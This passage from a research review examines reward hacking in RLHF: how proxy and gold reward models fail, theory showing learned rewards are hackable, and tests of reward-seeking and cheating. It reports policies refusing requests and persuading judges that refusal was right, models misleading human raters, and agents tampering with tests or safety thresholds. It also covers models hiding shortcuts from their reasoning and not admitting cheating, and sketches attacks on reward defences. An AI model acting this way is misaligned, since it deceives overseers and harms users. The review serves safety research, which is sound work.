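| Gold model with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The correlation was strongest, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a few reward models, and the negative one depends partly on including the squeezed model. The table also shows that the usual accuracy test, on answers from a dataset, can favour the reward model that is least accurate on the policy's own answers.

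Reward variance mainly predicts how fast training proceeds, rather than how well a reward model resists exploitation. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and sometimes fell. In a second experiment, one public reward model had the highest variance for every policy and raised the proxy reward most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the highest gold reward. The best reward model also differed between policies, which fits the drop that Malik and colleagues found when the reward model and the policy started from different models.

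Other studies differ on how well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy performance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance. *R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

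Better ways of counting errors have helped somewhat. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives more weight to the ranking mistakes that would do the most harm in training. This measure usually predicted policy performance better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a much higher correlation with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks achieve, but it tests only how well reward models adapt to individual users.

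Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to predict the whole curve instead of a single result. They start with answers that several people have rated. For a small KL divergence K, they derive

human-rated gain ≈ A√K + B·K

This has the same form as the best-of-n law of Gao and colleagues, but here the ratings determine both coefficients before any optimisation. A is proportional to the correlation between the proxy and the human ratings. B depends on how people rate the answers with extreme proxy scores, so two proxies with the same correlation can produce different curves. For example, with A = 1 and K = 0.1, the gain is 0.32 if B = 0 and 0.22 if B = −1.

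The formula predicted gains on new answers better than A alone did, but Choi and colleagues checked it only up to K = 0.1, about half the divergence of best-of-2. When they trained an actual policy, the gain was about half what their idealised calculation gives at the same divergence. The method could help a developer choose a proxy for gentle optimisation, but it can't predict when strong optimisation will start to make a policy worse.

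### When the gold model is wrong too

A gold reward model can reveal an exploit only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the proxy. Researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxy. Coste and colleagues argue that this imitates the real situation, because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. But a larger model can still learn the same bias as the proxy.

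In the GRM experiments, Yang and colleagues used a gold model trained on all of Unified-Feedback and drew the proxies' training examples from the same dataset. Suppose the judges behind that dataset tended to favour lists even when lists didn't help. The gold model would probably learn this preference and pass it to the proxies through its labels. A policy that added needless lists would then raise both the proxy and gold scores, and this would look like a real improvement in the experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their set-up, which can't capture cases where people choose an answer that only appears to match what they want.

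Gold models also make errors. For their smaller policies, Ono and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Skywork scorer from the reWordBench table as the gold model. Paraphrasing alone lowered that model's accuracy from 91% to 75%. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings by its win rate under the gold model. This keeps the comparison between methods fair, but a developer has no gold model to tune with and would probably get worse results.

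*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking failure. The researchers trained smaller judges to imitate the scores of a gold judge, a 120-billion-parameter language model. Some of the smaller judges scored responses immediately, while others reasoned first. After training, both kinds agreed with the gold judge to a similar extent on a fixed test.

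Policies trained with the direct judges showed the familiar pattern of rising proxy reward and falling gold reward. Policies trained with the reasoning judges also scored very highly under the gold judge, which would normally count as success. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that these policies had learned to refuse requests and persuade the judge that refusing was right. The gold judge's instructions already included a rule against outputs designed to win high scores.

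The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. An 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge. A researcher who saw only the two scores would have concluded that the reasoning judges had solved the problem.

### What judge models and people miss

Most of the win rates reported for InfoRM, Crome, CausalRM and similar methods come from judge models. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found that such judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that the judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction-following. This is a particular problem for testing these defences because many policies learn to exploit style. If a defence makes a policy's answers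 more polished but no more accurate, a judge model may count that as an improvement.

Researchers can remove some known biases from the comparison. Wu and colleagues repeated their comparison using only pairs of answers that differed in length by at most three tokens, and their reward model still won between 52% and 58% of the time. Length is therefore unlikely to explain its advantage, but tone or formatting still could.

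People are not always a safer choice of evaluator. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often people misjudged whether a model's output was correct. After RLHF, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on a question-answering task and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. People approved more outputs, but the outputs were not necessarily correct more often. The policies had become better at making wrong answers look right, so a higher human approval rate could itself result from exploitation.

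Human evaluations of these defences are also small. The tests of BNRM and Adv-RM each used about 50 examples per comparison. With 50 independent examples, a measured win rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences between defences.

### Rankings that change between papers

Some studies compare several defences in one set-up, but the researchers are usually testing a method of their own. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), for example, compares its own method with ensembles, WARM, ODIN and InfoRM. Tests on public benchmarks aren't always independent either. Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on their own reproduction of reWordBench, against baselines they had trained themselves.

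Ono and colleagues compared three older defences in their experiments with SignCert-PO: a variance-penalised ensemble; behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), which is designed to keep the policy close to behaviour covered by the training data; and AdvPO, which optimises the policy against a pessimistic estimate of the reward. The table gives each policy's percentage win rate against human-written answers.

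| Task and policy | No added defence | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 |

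The ensemble did worse than no added defence in all four summarisation settings, and BSPO did worse in two of them. Coste and colleagues got much better results with the same kind of ensemble, but they used five reward models. Ono and colleagues used three smaller ones to keep the total size similar to that of a single model. Their smaller size may not explain the gap, though, because using larger models in the ensemble didn't improve the result for Pythia 1B. Some of the other results come from a single run, so small differences in the table mean little.

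Other methods have had similar reversals. InfoRM and GRM both beat a standard reward model in their developers' tests but did worse than one in some later tests by other groups. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges led to a higher gold score, whereas Raychev and colleagues found that direct judges usually produced the higher peak.

These papers differ in their tasks, base models, gold models and tuning, so their results can conflict without anyone having made a mistake. The conflict suggests that a defence's advantage in one paper is weak evidence that it will help elsewhere.

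### Attackers who know the defence

Most tests of these defences use best-of-n sampling or ordinary reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on the defended reward, so it responds to the defence. But training starts from a sensible policy and tends to find the exploits that are easiest to reach. Adv-RM's dedicated attacker, for example, fooled a reward model far more often than prolonged ordinary training did.

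An attacker who knew how a defence worked could look for what it misses. Against a variance-penalised ensemble, they would search for outputs that every member overrates. Against IBL, which penalises unusual representations, they would search for bad outputs with a high score and an ordinary representation. *HARVE* proposes using examples of exploits to find the corresponding directions in the representation, then removing those directions from the weights of the reward head. The obvious attack on this defence is to look for exploits that raise the score along the remaining directions.

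Two papers from 2026 come closer to such a test. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* criticises existing defences for being static when the problem changes. It trains a "Hacker" to find exploits and an "Auditor" to recognise them from the reward model's representations. A harder test would be to train a new Hacker against the finished Auditor.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) used adversarially trained reward models to train policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters. These policies tended to stay closer to their starting point than policies trained with the original reward model, and in the 8-billion-parameter comparisons a judge model preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly increase this preference further. The results are useful evidence about ordinary training,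 but a policy trained only to maximise its reward tests the defence less severely than an attacker designed to defeat it.

### Small policies and short tasks

The policies in these experiments typically have between 1 and 8 billion parameters and write short answers to chat, summarisation or mathematics prompts, partly because training requires a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues limited their policies' answers to 2,048 tokens, but a full training run with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs.

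It's hard to predict from these experiments how well the defences would work on frontier systems. A more capable policy might find exploits a small one could never produce, while a larger reward model might detect more of them. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger. Size alone is not enough to protect a reward model, since an 8-billion-parameter policy fooled a gold judge 15 times its size.

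Tests on single answers would also miss exploits that are spread across a long task. An agent that works through hundreds of steps could exploit a reward model by combining actions that each look harmless.

### What would a convincing test look like?

Different people should design the test and the defence. The testers would put several spurious features into the preference data without telling the defence's developers what they were. One might be a fixed phrase, but others should be harder to detect, such as a confident tone or a habit of citing sources that don't support the claim. The developers would have to choose all their settings without access to the gold model.

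The testers would then optimise policies from several model families well past the point where a standard reward model fails, and publish the whole curve instead of the best checkpoint. For comparison, they would also test a standard reward model with a tuned KL penalty and early stopping, since a complicated defence is worth using only if it beats this simple one. A separate team, with full access to the reward model and a description of the defence, would look for bad outputs that score highly. If the developers repaired the reward model, the team would attack it again.

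At the end, human judges would compare the policies' answers without knowing which policy wrote which. They would need enough time and tools to check facts and run code. Some of the questions should have known answers, so the testers could measure how often the policies misled the judges. About 800 independent comparisons between two policies would give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%.

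## What can no improvement in the reward model's representation fix?

A reward model whose score depended only on causal features could still give those features slightly wrong weights. It would also have learned any mistakes the judges made when labelling its training data. Because it scores only what a policy produces, its scores could not show whether the policy would behave the same way if it expected no reward.

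### Almost every proxy is hackable

In the strict sense that Skalse and colleagues use, a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average total rewards under the two functions. A proxy can leave things out and still be unhackable if there are few policies to choose from. In their cleaning example, where the owner values three rooms equally, rewarding the robot for only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although it ignores the kitchen. Treating unequal rooms as equal is also safe if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning the kitchen alone, and the owner would disagree.

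That robot has only eight policies, because it either cleans each room or doesn't. A language model's policy is stochastic, meaning it gives each possible output a probability. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same reward or both rank all policies in the same order.

The proof uses the fact that expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state:

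J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy takes that action there, with later steps counting for less. Because of this linearity, mixing two policies also mixes their rewards. For example, suppose a chatbot can give three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 0.6 | 0.5 |
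| Best | 1 | 1 |

The proxy ranks every pair of answers correctly, but it can still rank policies incorrectly. A policy that always gives the decent answer has a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 0.5. A policy that gives the best answer 55% of the time and the bad one otherwise gets 0.55 on both. The second policy has the higher proxy reward but the lower true reward, so the proxy is hackable.

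The general argument is similar. For any policy, some mixture of the best and worst policies has the same true reward, and some mixture has the same proxy reward. If these mixtures differ, the two reward functions disagree about whether a mixture between them is better than the original policy. An unhackable proxy must therefore make the mixtures coincide for every policy, which means that it ranks all policies correctly. (The proof is harder for policies that can't commit to one of two plans at the start, but the result is the same.)

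For a chatbot that gives single answers, this requires the proxy to equal the true reward multiplied by a positive constant, plus a number that may depend on the prompt. A reward model that used only accuracy and safety, but gave safety 1% too much weight, would not meet this requirement.

Restricting the set of policies can help. For any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, and any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. If the chatbot above had to choose one answer and always give it, its proxy would be unhackable. However, restricting the set to policies with nearly the highest reward, or to nearly deterministic ones, isn't enough. The theorem applies to any set that includes a policy along with all sufficiently small changes to it. A KL limit leaves such a set around the reference policy, so it doesn't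 make a hackable proxy unhackable, though it can reduce the harm.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is very strict, because it counts every reversal, however small or unlikely. In the chatbot example, the policy with the highest proxy reward always gives the best answer, so full optimisation would do no harm. That proxy would not be hackable under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which counts a proxy as hackable only if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the base policy. Skalse and colleagues still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using them only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. Better features can make the reversals smaller and rarer, but almost no learned reward will avoid them entirely, so measuring how much true reward a policy loses is more useful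 than checking for any reversal.

### How much information would a safe reward need?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when the loss would be catastrophic if rewards depend only on outcomes. It compares two baselines. One is an uninformed policy. A robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, falls over and does little good or harm. The other is a highly capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward function and may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. The paper defines performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between these baselines.

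Their main theorem gives the minimum information that a proxy must contain about the true reward to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) · KL(V† ‖ v)

Here v is slightly above the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary reward function, and the KL divergence is between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities V† and v. The quantity p measures how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has an average probability, across the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these averages.

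A simplified case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. The outcomes are divided into 1,000 sets, and the agent will be able to reach the outcomes in only one set, but the developer doesn't know which. The proxy therefore needs to rank a safe outcome highest within each of many sets. An arbitrary proxy does this in 1% of sets. Raising this to 50% takes about 2.3 bits of information per set, or 2,300 bits in total. A million sets would require 2.3 million bits, and each preference label provides at most one bit.

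The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software and earns reward for preventing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so the code still passes. A developer could correct the reward after noticing this, but could not list every such failure in advance.

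Marklund and colleagues suggest that a safe proxy might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes, each taking terabytes to describe. That seems too pessimistic, because the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of their descriptions. In the example above, each set requires 2.3 bits, even if describing one outcome takes a terabyte.

The theorem's assumptions are also strong. The agent knows its environment and fully maximises the proxy. The true reward is independent of which outcomes the agent can reach, and the rewards of different outcomes are independent of each other. A second version allows similar outcomes to share a reward, but the rewards of different groups are still independent. Like the data bound of Aouad and colleagues, the theorem therefore leaves out most of what a robust representation could contribute. It is a warning about preferences with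 little structure, and whether human preferences have enough structure to avoid the problem is an open question.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, for any limit on how much information a proxy can contain, some proxy within that limit does better than the harmless baseline if a KL penalty restricts the agent by the right amount. The proof doesn't show how strong the penalty should be.

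### When the judges are wrong

A reward model can tolerate random mistakes in its labels much better than systematic ones. If judges choose the better answer 90% of the time and a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the better answer still wins 70% of the time, so the reward model can learn the right order with enough data. But suppose judges approve 60% of correct answers with dull explanations and 70% of wrong answers with persuasive ones. A reward model that predicted approval perfectly would score the wrong answers higher, and more labels from the same judges would reinforce the mistake.

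In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct rose after training, by 24.1 percentage points on question answering and 18.3 on programming. The researchers also tested a perfect reward, given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every unit test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, this reward did not encourage the policy to improve its explanations. People generally found them unconvincing, so they often marked themselves as unsure.

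This comparison suggests that the policies became misleading because of the imperfect reward, not simply because they were trained with reinforcement learning. It also shows that approval is unreliable in both directions, since a developer who relied on it could have rejected a policy that had become more accurate.

Later work has found the same weakness in other judges. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies led a much larger judge model to rate refusals as correct. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both people and judge models can be unreliable at detecting exploits by agents that work in a computer terminal. The benchmark therefore includes detectable exploits in its tasks, so that a program can record when an agent uses one. This measures exploitation without a judge, but it covers only the planted exploits and would be hard to do for essays or medical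 advice.

A reward model's representation might contain better information about correctness than its judges have. But if the labels favour persuasiveness, training pushes the head towards rewarding persuasiveness instead. Developers need better labels to fix this.

### Policies that act on beliefs about the grader

A policy may also learn to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, call this reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a model that was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

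Models may distrust claims in a prompt, so the researchers used training to change the models' beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation favours ordinary loops. For the other copy, the documents implied the reverse. The researchers included this conflict because a model that learns only that graders like list comprehensions might infer that users like them too.

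The measure is the grader gap:

grader gap = (share of list comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when the grader prefers loops)

For example, if the first copy uses list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both the grader and the other authority would have a gap near zero, and one that followed the other authority would have a negative gap.

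The researchers tested checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool, then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. In both tests, changing the model's beliefs about the grader changed its behaviour much more at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

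The researchers checked the measure on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit rewards. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A second model trained this way, which seemed to have learned exploitation less thoroughly, changed much less. The researchers also trained three models to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and on short Python tasks the measure correctly identified whom each had learned to please.

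A better representation can't help a reward model distinguish between policies that give the same output for different reasons, because the model receives only the prompt and the output. If one policy gives an honest answer because it is honest and another gives the same answer because it expects honesty to earn reward, both must get the same score. They may behave differently once nobody is grading them. This problem is closer to goal misgeneralisation than to an error in the reward, which could be correct on every output in training.

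The study's models learned from documents what graders reward, without needing trial and error. If a policy's training data described a reward model's bias against cautious answers, the policy might similarly exploit that bias, although the study did not test this.

The results don't show that learned reward models cause reward-seeking. The graders in Højmark and colleagues' example documents are automatic checks, and the o3 checkpoints were not the released model. Reward-seeking and reward exploitation can also occur separately. A policy might skip difficult tests out of habit without considering the grader, while a reward-seeking policy might behave well because it expects good behaviour to earn reward. A more accurate reward model would still help with the reward-seeking policy wherever that policy expects to be graded.

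### Penalising what the policy admits

A grader that also read the policy's written reasoning might notice attempts to exploit the reward. But training on that reasoning can teach the policy to hide its exploits. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied its penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google uses the accident to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

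A reward model with better features might not have prevented this. The policy determines what its reasoning includes, so a reward model that detected admissions perfectly would still miss a shortcut the policy left out. The same concern applies to the hidden-state penalty that Wu and Tang tested.

The accident is a single case, and it concerns where the penalty applied, not how well a reward model represented the task. It doesn't show that penalising shortcuts visible in a policy's actions would backfire, but it suggests that developers should keep some evidence out of training so they can check whether a policy that admits to fewer exploits is behaving better.

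### How often do current models cheat?

Despite these limits, some of the newest models rarely cheat in tests. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results. It records that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that those two companies made the seven models with the lowest rates, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time.

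The test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using.

Other tests from 2026 found very different rates of cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks in July. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A Chinese news report (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*) gives the rates and adds that reading the models' reasoning did not reveal every case. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tools. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a much higher rate that the evaluator METR found for Claude Opus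 4.6 on an early version of MirrorCode, a set of coding tasks.

| Test | Models | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | 20 | 0.8% to 62.8% |
| AI Security Institute | 5 | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 13 | 0% to 13.9% |
| Early MirrorCode | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 80% |

These tests use different tasks and definitions, so the difference between 14.1% for GPT-5.4 in July and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show how much cheating has fallen over time. Gray Swan's results show only that some current models cheat far less than others.

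They are also weak evidence about learned reward models. Deleting another team's file is a different failure from padding an answer or flattering a user, and Gray Swan measures sycophancy separately. A low rate could come from a better reward, more secure training environments or other safety training. It could also come from a reward-seeking model that recognises a test and expects honest work to score well. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so models are unlikely to have memorised them, but they could still recognise that they are being tested.

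The low rates are still encouraging. GPT-6.2 Astra's reward was almost certainly hackable in Skalse and colleagues' strict sense, yet the model cheated nearly 80 times less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same scenarios. The AI Security Institute also thinks that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not just on how capable the model is.
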